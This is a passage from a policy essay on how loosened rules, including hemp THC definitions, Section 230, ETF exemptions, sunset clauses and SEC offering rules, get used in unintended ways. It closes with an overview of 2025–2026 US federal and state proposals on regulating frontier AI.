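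The definition makes sense for a plant, which would be a poor way to get intoxicated at that concentration. It does not work for candy, because the sugar counts toward the weight. A gummy with 4 grams of dry ingredients can contain 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC without exceeding the limit, so a 5-milligram gummy of the kind sold in gas stations is easily legal under the 2018 definition.

The definition also covered only one form of THC. Producers could therefore sell delta-8 and delta-10 THC, its close chemical relatives. They could also sell cannabis flower rich in THCA, which met the limit until heating turned the THCA into THC.

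Sellers who did this were using the rule as written. Kevin Sabet, who leads a group opposed to marijuana legalization, says in *THC ban takes effect in days* (Reed, 2026) that Congress never meant to legalize intoxicating THC and that the industry exploited a drafting error. If he is right, only Congress could fix the error.

The industry estimates that the market it built accounts for more than $30 billion in revenue and over 200,000 jobs. These figures are probably high, because they come from a group lobbying to save that market. Opponents mainly complain that the products look like candy and that gas stations and convenience stores sell them with fewer safeguards than licensed marijuana shops. These complaints are serious, but they do not measure how many people the products have hurt.

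Congress rewrote the definition in November 2025, in the package that ended a government shutdown. The new version differs in three ways:

- The 0.3% limit applies to all forms of THC together, including THCA.
- A finished product can contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar compounds per container. A 5-milligram gummy is more than 12 times over that limit.
- Products with compounds that the cannabis plant cannot make naturally, or that producers made outside the plant, no longer count as hemp.

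Only part of this took effect on schedule. The exclusion of compounds that the plant cannot make came into force on November 12, 2026 (NORML, *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect*, 2026). In September, Congress had postponed most of the rest until December 11, the day government funding runs out (Hasse, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*, 2026).

In early December the dispute was still unresolved. Fourteen Republican senators had urged President Trump to oppose another delay. On November 17, Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the Hemp Guardrails Act, which would raise the THC limit to 1%, set a minimum age of 21, require independent testing and ban smokable hemp flower.

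The new definition is likely to affect some people nobody was complaining about. Some non-intoxicating CBD oils contain traces of THC and may exceed the limit per container. Shops get no grace period for products already on their shelves, and people who own the products could in principle face federal charges. A better definition would have had almost no downside in 2018, but seven years later Congress had to choose between protecting a large industry and removing the products it objected to.

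### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is much harder to judge. It provides that a website is not legally the publisher or speaker of what others post on it. A separate provision protects websites that remove offensive material in good faith.

Two members of the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York court decision. The online service Prodigy ran message boards and removed posts that broke its rules. After a user posted an allegedly defamatory message about Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, the court held Prodigy responsible because it controlled what appeared on its boards. A service that had removed nothing would have been safer, so the decision gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts* explains that Section 230 was supposed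 to undo that decision. Cox gives his own account in Cox (2020).

In 1997, a year after Section 230 became law, a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that it barred any lawsuit over a publisher's usual decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or change something. Other courts followed. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024) lists Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist among the companies that courts have protected, along with internet providers, libraries and employers who give their staff computer access. In 2019 a federal judge wrote that the law now protected activities "undreamt of in 1996".

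Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* points out that courts could have read the law narrowly, for example by letting people sue a website that knew about harmful posts and kept them up. The broad reading therefore belongs with the legal theories that stretch a rule, except that most judges accepted it.

Section 230 has had very large benefits. Sites that host reviews, videos, forums and political arguments could hardly operate if every post might lead to a lawsuit. Cox (2022) notes in *Section 230 Retrospective* that the law's defenders include people who want controversial speech online and people who want websites to moderate it responsibly. Both groups think they would lose if the law changed.

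The harms fell on fewer people but were often severe. A person defamed by an anonymous user can sue the user but usually not the website. The law always allowed federal criminal prosecutions, but it overrode conflicting state laws, which limited what state prosecutors and victims could do about websites that carried sex trafficking advertisements. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, 22 years after the original law. It has considered many broader changes since, but none had passed when Brannon and Holmes wrote.

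The law is unusually difficult to fix because some of its opponents want websites to remove more content and others want them to remove less. Repealing it would not settle the dispute, since the First Amendment would still protect some of the decisions the law now protects.

### Exchange-traded funds

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) pools investors' money, as a mutual fund does, but its shares trade on a stock exchange all day at market prices. Only large trading firms deal with the fund directly, exchanging big blocks of its shares for the assets it holds. The Investment Company Act of 1940 did not provide for such funds, so each one needed an SEC exemption from parts of it.

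The SEC approved the first ETF in 1992 and granted more than 300 orders over the next 27 years, each with its own conditions, according to the SEC's *Exchange-Traded Funds* (2019). The earliest funds copied broad American stock indexes. Later ones held bonds and foreign shares, followed custom indexes, or had managers who picked the investments. By the end of 2018, about 2,000 ETFs held $3.32 trillion, around 16% of the assets in all registered investment companies.

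The SEC did not foresee the growth of ETFs, just as Congress did not foresee THC drinks. Heinrichs (2019), writing for the fund industry's trade association in *The ETF Rule*, says the agency had no idea how popular ETFs would become or how many orders it would issue. But the SEC learned about new kinds of fund as they appeared, because a sponsor whose plans did not fit an existing order had to ask for another, and the agency could then add conditions. From 2000 onward, its orders also let a sponsor launch further funds of the same kind without asking again.

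In 2019 the SEC replaced most of the orders with a single rule. Funds that list their shares on an exchange, publish their holdings every day and meet other conditions no longer have to apply for an order. The agency withdrew the old orders for funds that the rule covers, and most commenters supported this, presumably because the new rule was at least as convenient. Under the proposal, leveraged funds, which try to multiply an index's daily gains or losses, would have to keep operating under their own orders, as would a new kind of fund that did not reveal its holdings daily.

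The system had drawbacks. Applying for an order was slow and expensive, which favored sponsors who could afford lawyers, and competing funds operated under different conditions. The SEC first proposed a general rule in 2008 but did not adopt one for another 11 years. The market's size shows that investors liked the product, but not that it was safe.

### What separates the good cases from the bad

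| Loosening | Who made it | What officials could see | First repair | Years until repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy trading, 2000 | Congress | Almost nothing about trades on exempt markets | Rules for price-setting contracts, 2008 | 8 |
| Private swaps, 2000 | Congress | No reliable data on credit default swaps | Mandatory reporting, 2010 | 10 |
| Hemp, 2018 | Congress | Products on open sale | New definition, 2025, in force in part from 2026 | 7 |
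| Section 230, 1996 | Congress, then the courts | Mostly public websites | Exception for sex trafficking, 2018 | 22 |
| ETFs, 1992 | SEC, one order at a time | Each new kind of fund, before it opened | New conditions over time; a general rule in 2019 | Not applicable |

**Definitions.** The hemp law is the best example of a definition that relies on one measurable trait. Such a definition is easy to apply and gives honest people certainty, but it also lets everyone see exactly what to avoid. Chemists could design around a limit of 0.3% delta-9 THC much more easily than around a test of whether a product intoxicates people. The 2025 version partly fixes this by including compounds with similar effects to THC. The 2008 energy rules went further by basing coverage on a contract's effect on prices. Broader tests like these have the drawback that Justice Frankfurter saw in *Howey*, since people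 can't always tell in advance whether they are covered.

Reporting matters most when the activity is otherwise hard to see. Better data might have let the CFTC notice Amaranth's move while it was happening, and would at least have shown banks how exposed AIG was. Reporting would have done little about hemp, because officials could already see the gummies at gas stations but had no law that made the products illegal.

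Whether a rule was loosened by statute or by revocable order seems to matter in all five cases. Congress took at least seven years to make a first repair to any of the laws, while the SEC could change the conditions for the next ETF as soon as it saw a problem with the last one. An agency can also run a smaller experiment by letting one company try something before it lets everyone.

Individual orders would not work for every new activity, though. The SEC handled about 12 ETF orders a year on average, while Phua and colleagues counted 5,935 ICOs, most of them from only a few years. A system that took one application at a time could not have kept up. ETF sponsors were also mostly established firms that wanted to operate legally, while ICO scammers would not have applied.

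Rule 506(c) fits this account poorly. It defines its buyers largely by a single measurable trait, wealth. Its reporting consists of one short form, and Congress ordered the rule by statute. It therefore resembles the bad cases, yet it probably explains only a small part of ICO fraud. These features may make harmful repurposing more likely or harder to correct, but they don't guarantee it.

### Why failures are easier to remember

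All these examples suffer from selection bias, because a loosening that ends badly gets a commission, a lawsuit or a nickname like "the Enron loophole", and so is more likely to be remembered than one that works. The same bias affects broader claims. For example, *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* (Sinha, 2025) quotes Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr's observation that significant deregulation came before all three of the worst financial crashes of the past century.

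How strongly Barr's observation that all three crashes followed deregulation counts against it depends on how common deregulation is. If there is an 80% chance that some significant deregulation took place in the ten years before any given date, the chance that all three crashes would follow one by pure coincidence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the chance of deregulation is only 30%, the chance of coincidence falls to less than 3%, and the pattern would be much stronger evidence. A legislator deciding whether to loosen a rule needs to know how often loosening led to serious harm, which Barr's observation doesn't show.

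Bias can also make early loosening look better than it was. If nobody discovers a harm, the loosening that caused it looks like a success, as private swaps would have in 2006. A successful product also makes the rule behind it look wiser than it was. Someone might well have chosen ETFs as a good example because they grew to $3.32 trillion, and overlooked exempt products that failed unnoticed.

A fairer test would list loosenings first and then look at what happened after each one. The JOBS Act comes close to this because it loosened several rules at once, so the uneventful changes cannot be left out. None of them led to harm close to that of AIG's collapse. The Act's on-ramp seems to have produced more IPOs without making them cheaper. Few companies used public advertising, crowdfunding stayed small, and Regulation A produced several hundred ordinary offerings along with Longfin.

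One Act is a tiny sample, and it covers only securities. Researchers could do the same for every exemption that several agencies granted in a given year, and for time-limited measures such as the moratoria on commercial spaceflight rules and internet taxes. They would need to record the intended users before checking who actually used each rule. Most of the entries would probably be unremarkable. Nobody has much reason to write about such cases, so the examples that reach legislators are a poor guide to how often these rules are used in unintended ways.

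## Do expiry dates and review clauses correct a permissive rule in time?

Cases in which a loosened rule caused no trouble would come to light more often if somebody had to examine every loosened rule. Lawmakers can arrange this in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Clause | What sets it off | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date in the law | The rule ends |
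| Review clause | A date or interval in the law | The rule continues |
| Agency look-back | An agency's own promise to study its rule | The rule continues |
| Event-based trigger | Something measurable, such as a fatal accident or the hundredth filing of a certain kind | Depends on whether the drafters made the consequence automatic |

An expiry date restores protection when it applies to a permission, but removes it when it applies to a safeguard. If Congress had limited Rule 506(c) to five years, the ban on advertising would have returned in September 2018 unless sellers had won a vote to extend the rule. If Congress had instead put the five-year limit only on the duty to verify buyers, that duty would have ended while advertising continued, unless investors had won a vote to keep it.

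A moratorium on regulation works as a permission, because companies can go ahead without safety rules or taxes while it lasts. When it ends, there may be no older rule to return to. The government regains the power to write rules, but any new rules come later, if at all.

### Spaceflight

In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from proposing rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. Companies had to tell passengers in writing what the risks were and that the government had not certified the vehicle. The FAA could still regulate to protect people on the ground. Congress set this "learning period" to end in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

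Congress has since moved the date repeatedly, sometimes by only a few months. In October 2023 it was January 1, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2023). It was March 8, 2024 by the time GAO reported on the subject, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* now lists January 1, 2028. These extensions have lengthened the pause from eight years to 23.

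In 2015 Congress ordered the FAA to report on the industry's progress and to commission an independent study, which the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published in April 2023. RAND recommended letting the ban expire and giving the FAA the resources to regulate. It did not find that the ban had helped companies agree on voluntary safety standards, which industry groups wanted before any regulation. The FAA also told Congress in 2023 that the country was "ready for the sunset of the moratorium". In December 2024 Congress extended the ban by three years in a defense bill, without asking for any new reports.

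A senior SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage". Spacecraft designs do still differ widely, so a rule written around one of them could keep out a safer one. But the FAA's industry advisory committee wanted to wait until flights were routine and frequent, which it said could take decades. Of 36 suborbital flights with people aboard, one ended in a fatal accident, a failure rate of 2.8%. With so few flights, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 14%. At the 2023 pace of a dozen crewed operations a year, data will remain scarce for a long time, so waiting for enough of it could delay rules indefinitely.

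*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, offers the ban as a model for AI policy and credits it with helping to create a thriving space industry. That is doubtful because, by GAO's figures, only 12 of the 124 commercial space operations in 2023 carried people. The ban concerns only the safety of those on board, so it can't have contributed much to the other 112. The center also believes the FAA now has enough flight data to write rules based on evidence, which is a reason to let the ban end.

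The 2004 law also contained an event-based trigger, which allows the FAA to regulate a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone aboard, or come close to doing so. In 2014 a Virgin Galactic test flight crashed, killing one crew member and injuring another, and the FAA issued no new rules. That may have been the right decision, since the federal crash investigators did not recommend any. But the trigger does not require the FAA to act, even after a death.

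If the ban does end in January 2028, the FAA will only then be able to propose rules to protect passengers. A federal rule usually takes 18 to 24 months, so the first one would arrive between mid-2029 and early 2030, about 25 years after the ban began.

### Internet taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states and local governments from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It also banned taxes that treated online sales worse than sales in shops. Congress extended the moratorium eight times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*. One extension lasted seven years and another 11 days. Congress made the moratorium permanent in early 2016.

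The renewals did some good. By 2004 several states were taxing broadband over telephone lines, arguing that it was a telecommunications service and not internet access. Congress changed the definition of internet access to cover broadband, let states tax internet telephone calls, and ordered a study of how the moratorium affected state revenue. Without an expiry date, Congress might have taken much longer to revisit a technical definition.

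But legislators can renew a law without examining all of it. The Act listed circumstances in which a state could not require an online seller to collect tax. Some businesses stretched these provisions by setting up "Internet kiosks" and separate dot-com subsidiaries and claiming that the new operations did not have to collect sales tax. Critics called this an abuse of the definition, and the issue was still in dispute in 2016, after eight renewals.

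Since 1998 a grandfather clause had let states keep the internet access taxes they already had, and seven states were still collecting a combined $563 million a year under it. When Congress made the moratorium permanent, it also set the clause to expire on June 30, 2020. This reversed the defaults, because companies now kept their exemption if Congress did nothing, while the states needed a vote to keep their revenue. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the moratorium could cost state and local governments up to $6.5 billion a year, although that assumes all of them would otherwise tax internet access.

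### Cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a permissive rule that protects companies from lawsuits they might otherwise face for warning each other or the government about hacking attempts, including antitrust claims for cooperating with competitors. Companies are protected if they follow the Act's terms, which include removing personal information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

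Congress gave the Act ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026, when it lapsed again for several days. Congress then extended it to September 30 (law firm DWT, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026), and a stopgap funding bill moved the date to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

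Hardly anyone in Congress argued that the cyber information-sharing law had failed. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) describes support from both parties for a long renewal, and a House committee approved one unanimously. But the expiry date gave Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, leverage in an unrelated dispute. He won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

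The harm from the lapses is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service had warned that companies' sharing of threat information might collapse. Michael Daniel, who runs an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", although the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. Companies had some reason to keep sharing because the lapses were short and a Senate bill would have made the protections retroactive, but a long lapse could do much more harm.

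The short extensions have not updated the law either. Its definitions still do not explicitly cover artificial intelligence or the equipment that controls pipelines and dams. When a law is about to expire, Congress can act fastest by changing only the date. Letting a permission lapse also does not always make the public safer, because the earlier law can be more dangerous.

### Who gains from an expiry date?

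Legal scholars disagree about whether laws should expire. Jacob Gersen makes the general case for expiry dates in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Early mistakes tend to last in a permanent law because it is hard to repeal. Supporters of a temporary law have to get it passed again, but lawmakers then decide with more information than they had the first time. Gersen thinks the case is strongest for newly recognized risks, which lawmakers understand least.

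Expiry dates make interest groups lobby again before each renewal, and a common worry is that politicians like them for the campaign contributions this brings in. The total may not be higher, because a group that expects to pay again should pay less the first time. The repeated lobbying still takes effort and favors groups that can afford to keep doing it.

Roberta Romano of Yale Law School applied similar reasoning to finance in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She argues that Congress tends to pass major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong, and often adopts proposals that were already in circulation. She wants these laws to expire after some years unless Congress reviews and renews them, and she wants regulators to have more room to grant exemptions so that they can learn by experiment.

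John Coffee, who had warned senators about boiler rooms in 2011, disagreed with this approach in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that financial firms are organized and follow Congress all the time, while investors pay attention only after a crash. Regulation therefore tightens after a crisis and loosens as the public loses interest. If a safeguard comes up for renewal in a quiet year, the firms can end it by blocking the vote.

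Romano and Coffee were arguing about rules that protect investors, and their disagreement mostly disappears when the rule is a permission. Romano's concern about laws written with little information also applies to the JOBS Act, which Congress passed when, as John Coates told senators, nobody knew whether its benefits would outweigh the extra fraud. Coffee's argument, too, supports an expiry date for a permission, because the organized firms would need a vote to keep it and inattentive investors would regain the old protection by default.

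Having a permission end by default seems to protect the public less than one might expect. The companies kept their moratorium in both the spaceflight and internet tax cases, although the tax moratorium lapsed for a time between 2003 and 2004. One reason is that Congress often attached the extensions to much larger bills. The latest extension of the spaceflight moratorium was in a defense bill, and several of the short internet tax extensions were in spending bills. Members who wanted a moratorium to end would have had to vote against funding the government or the military. An expiry date therefore protects the public only if renewal needs a separate vote. Congress can write that requirement into a law, but a later Congress can override it.

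Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunsets from experiments. A sunset limits how long a rule lasts. An experimental law also limits which people or places it covers, so that evaluators can compare people inside the experiment with similar people outside it. Congress could have first allowed public advertising only for offerings below a certain size, or only in some states. Companies just outside the limit would have complained, with some reason, of unequal treatment. Rule 506(c) instead allowed advertising everywhere at once, so later reviewers had no comparison group outside the rule.

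### The JOBS Act's one-way review

Congress put no expiry date on the exemptions in the JOBS Act, but it did include a review clause for Regulation A. The SEC had to review the offering cap within two years and every two years after that. If it thought an increase was appropriate, it had to raise the cap, and if it left the cap alone, it had to explain why to Congress. The clause did not require it to consider a lower cap or stricter conditions.

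| Review due by | What happened to the cap |
|---|---|
| April 2014 | Stayed at $50 million, before the new rules were in force |
| April 2016 | Stayed at $50 million |
| April 2018 | Stayed at $50 million, though the House voted for $75 million |
| April 2020 | The SEC proposed $75 million in March, effective a year later |
| April 2022, 2024 and 2026 | Stayed at $75 million |

The 2018 review came at a good time to look for abuse, since in April the SEC froze the profits that Longfin's insiders had made after misusing Regulation A. But Congress had told the agency only to consider raising the offering cap. *SEC Proposed Rule Changes For Exempt Offerings* reports that the House voted in March to raise the cap, and that shares in most companies that had used Regulation A to list on an exchange were trading below their offering price. Its author, a lawyer who works on such offerings, blames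 the way they were sold, not the exemption.

The SEC had also committed its staff to report on Regulation A's effect on fundraising and investor protection within five years of the 2015 rules. The staff delivered the report on March 4, 2020, according to the SEC, and the agency proposed the higher cap the same day. Crowdfund Insider's *SEC Publishes Report on Reg A+* notes that Tier 2 offerings came to $2.216 billion, mostly in real estate. Congress had presented the exemption mainly as a route for growing companies that were not ready for a full IPO, so the review did find a shift in how people were using it. No one has shown that this shift caused harm, and a higher cap may have been sensible. But the public had no chance to discuss the evidence before the agency made its proposal.

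### The safeguards that stayed a proposal

Nobody had to review Rule 506(c) by any particular date, although the SEC knew it would need to watch the new market. On July 10, 2013, the day it adopted the rule, it also proposed a set of reporting requirements in SEC's *Amendments to Regulation D, Form D and Rule 156* (2013). A seller would have had to:

- file a first Form D at least 15 days before starting to advertise, instead of up to 15 days after the first sale
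- file a closing notice within 30 days of the end of the offering
- send the SEC its written advertising, on a temporary basis
- include warnings in that advertising, for example that only accredited investors could buy

A seller who had failed to file the notices in the previous five years would have lost access to Rule 506 for future offerings until a year after catching up. The penalty would have addressed a weakness dating from 1989, when the SEC stopped making the exemption depend on filing. The SEC had created Form D in 1982 partly to collect evidence for improving its rules, but by 2013 it knew that some sellers weren't filing it. It also lacked complete figures for the money raised, because sellers did not have to report when they finished an offering.

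Early filing would have replaced the warning sign that officials and buyers lost when advertising became legal. State regulators told the SEC that it would let them check, after seeing an advertisement, whether the seller was at least trying to comply. Under the existing rule, a company that advertises in June and makes its first sale in September need not file until late September. Under the proposal, it would have had to file by mid-May or early June, depending on when in June it began advertising.

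But honest founders could easily break the rule by accident. Someone who talked about raising money at a public event before filing would have been late, and losing access to Rule 506 for a year could put a start-up out of business. The SEC proposed a 30-day grace period for a first mistake in each offering. It also decided not to remove the exemption from the current offering, because that would have made every sale in it illegal.

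The SEC also told its staff to study whether sellers' checks were keeping out unaccredited buyers, whether the rule was bringing in new money or only moving it from other kinds of offering, and whether fraud was increasing. The plan set no deadline for this work. The SEC expected to get much of the information from the proposed filings.

The comment period on the SEC's proposed safeguards closed on September 23, 2013. Public advertising became legal the same day, according to CCBJ, a magazine for corporate lawyers. The SEC reopened the comment period four days later but never adopted the proposal. Nearly ten years later, improvements to Form D were still only on the agency's agenda, according to *Revisiting Regulation D* (2023).

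Congress had ordered the SEC to allow advertising but had not required it to adopt the reporting rules. A company that disliked those rules only needed the agency to do nothing. Coffee thought an expiring safeguard would give financial firms much the same advantage.

### When would a review have caught the token boom?

Rule 506(c) took effect in September 2013, so a three-year review would have taken place in September 2016. ICOs raised only about $225 million in all of 2016, and most of that was unrelated to the exemption. The DAO had raised its money four months before the review date, but it had claimed no exemption, so a reviewer who read only the filings would have missed it. The rule would have looked harmless, and under a three-year sunset clause Congress would very likely have renewed it until September 2019, when the boom was over.

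A five-year review in September 2018 would have had plenty of evidence to examine, but it would have come too late for many of that year's offerings. Telegram had raised its $1.7 billion by March, and about 65% of the token notices that Guseva counted for 2018 came in the first half.

Whether a fixed review comes in time is largely luck. The evidence became reasonably clear with the DAO Report in July 2017, and the rush of filings was past its peak by the middle of 2018, which left a window of about a year. If reviews come every *T* years and the trouble could start at any time, the chance that one falls inside a window of *w* years is *w*/*T* (as long as *w* is no larger than *T*). For a one-year window, the chance is one in two with reviews every two years, one in three with reviews every three years and one in five with reviews every five years. More frequent reviews improve the odds but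 use up staff time, and most would find nothing.

A trigger requires action when activity reaches a set level, rather than on a set date. MarketWatch's rough count was 44 token notices in 2017 and 287 in 2018. The table shows roughly when a law would have required action if its trigger had been two or three times the previous year's total. These estimates assume that notices arrived evenly through 2018 in MarketWatch's count and at the average pace of the first half in Guseva's.

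| Trigger | MarketWatch's count | Guseva's count |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the 2017 total | 88 notices, late April 2018 | 48 notices, end of March 2018 |
| Three times the 2017 total | 132 notices, mid-June 2018 | 72 notices, mid-May 2018 |

Every version of the trigger fires between March and June 2018, three to six months before a five-year review. That timing depends on somebody keeping a running count, because a trigger that compared completed years would not fire until January 2019. A trigger based on money could have fired sooner. The notices for 2017 had a stated value of just over $2 billion, so a $1 billion threshold would have been crossed before the end of that year.

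Nobody would have written a trigger for tokens in 2012, though good thresholds are easy to choose in hindsight. Token sales would not have set off a general trigger based on the amount raised under Regulation D, because $2 billion is about 0.1% of the $1.72 trillion raised in 2017. To catch them, the trigger would have had to respond to fast growth in any new kind of product, and many harmless products grow fast when they are new.

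Speed also matters once the trigger is met. If the trigger had only started the rule-writing process, the new rule would have taken effect between late 2019 and mid-2020, after most of the sellers had gone. A duty to file before advertising, written in advance and applied automatically for a year, could have reached some of the exempt token sales of 2018, but not Telegram's, nor the much larger number of sellers who ignored the rules.

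### What data each clause needs

| Clause | What officials must find out | Data they need |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | Whether the rule did more good than harm, compared with not having it | Results for similar sellers or places outside the rule |
| Review clause or look-back | Who uses the rule, for what, and how it turns out | A closing report on each offering, matched with complaints and fraud cases |
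| Event-based trigger | Whether something new is growing quickly | Early notices from nearly every seller, with a searchable description of the product |

The 2013 proposal would have supplied much of the information in the second and third rows. The closing notice would have shown how much each offering raised, and the early notice would have arrived early enough to be useful. But unless sellers must describe their products in a standard way, officials could receive thousands of notices and still miss a new product.

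Sellers' filings cannot fill the first row, because it concerns what would have happened without the rule. Finding that out takes an experiment of the kind Ranchordás describes, or at least a staggered start, and lawmakers have to plan either one before the rule takes effect. Without one, a sunset clause forces Congress to vote by a set date but leaves it with little evidence, and the people who have built businesses on the permission will be the most vocal.

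If a trigger imposes stricter duties once filings reach a certain number, sellers have a reason not to file. The trigger therefore needs a real penalty for failing to file, and a second source of data that doesn't rely on sellers, since few token sellers filed Form D at all. Complaints to state regulators could be that source. They would come later than filings, because people usually complain after losing money, but they would include sellers who never filed.

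The SEC could have avoided some of these difficulties by bringing the reporting rules into force at the same time as it lifted the advertising ban. Congress had given it 90 days to lift the ban and it took more than a year, so it had time to finish both. Companies that wanted to advertise would then have had a reason to help settle the details of the reporting rules quickly, whereas they had no reason to want those rules once advertising was legal.

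## What would current proposals for AI permit, displace or time-limit?

The dispute over AI law in the United States raises the same problem of sequence as the SEC's advertising and reporting rules. Congress could block state regulation of AI companies before any federal rules exist, when it passes federal rules, or not at all.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law that displaces state AI rules. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that have not passed when a new Congress begins in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

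Most of the serious proposals concern "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. The state laws and federal bills define these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on the largest developers.

### The moratorium of 2025

The first and broadest proposal was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which House Republicans put into a large budget bill in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that states could not have enforced laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. The sponsors offered no federal rules in exchange. They cut the term to five years when the proposal ran into trouble, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

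House Republican leaders considered trying again that November in the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez (2025), *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. Congress had extended the spaceflight moratorium the same way a year earlier. The AI measure did not make it into the bill.

Fu and Phillips-Robins, in a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that Congress rarely displaces state law without putting federal rules in its place. Exceptions include the internet tax moratorium and, for the most part, the 2000 law on swaps. The tax moratorium mainly cost states revenue, while the swaps law contributed to the collapse of AIG. The 2025 proposal is therefore unusual, but this history doesn't prove that a moratorium without federal rules always ends badly.

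### What the White House has done without Congress

President Trump's December 2025 executive order put pressure on states over their AI laws, which an executive order cannot repeal. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. It also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would leave states in charge of some matters, including child safety.

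Pressure from the administration can stop a state bill without a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026 that died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator and will join the state senate. Nothing prevents Utah from passing the bill next year.

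In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and laws protecting children. Existing federal agencies, rather than a new regulator, would supervise AI. Companies would gain a lasting exemption from state rules on development, with little new regulation at the federal level.

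The administration's attitude changed markedly after April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In June Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day review before release. By December the White House's AI task force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The executive branch now does some of what it had objected to states doing, but no statute sets the terms, so a later president could easily drop it.

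### What the states have passed

Three states have laws on frontier AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, except for Illinois's audit requirement, which begins in 2028. All three require large developers to report serious safety incidents and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of many deaths or at least $1 billion in damage. The table compares these laws with the federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. Most of the table follows the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison.

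| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |
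| Outside audits | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months |

SB 53 has no expiry date, but state officials must recommend each year whether to update its main definitions. New York relies on an agency that can write rules. Either arrangement lets the state respond to new kinds of model without putting the whole law up for renewal.

Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and lets companies test AI products under agreements that reduce their legal exposure. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but shortly before then legislators extended it to July 2027. If it lapsed, consumers would lose the disclosure requirement and companies would lose access to the testing agreements.

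Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect in its original form. It would have required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower law that starts in 2027. The delay served the purpose of a sunset clause, because legislators reconsidered the law before it became established, but they did so without any experience of how it worked.

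The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed review schedule. The European Commission must consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. It must report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that, and propose amendments if needed. These reviews can lead to tighter or looser rules, whereas the JOBS Act's review of Regulation A covered only whether to raise a cap.

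### The draft of June 2026

The Obernolte–Trahan draft, the Great American AI Act, was the first prominent bipartisan proposal to combine preemption with substantial federal duties. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a risk plan and follow it. They would also have to hire auditors, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to judge whether the plan was good enough and whether the company was following it.

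In return, states could not enforce any law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model. Their general laws and their rules on how companies use or deploy AI would still apply, and injured people could still sue under common law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) defines "development" under the draft as whatever a developer does, or directs others to do, before deploying the model.

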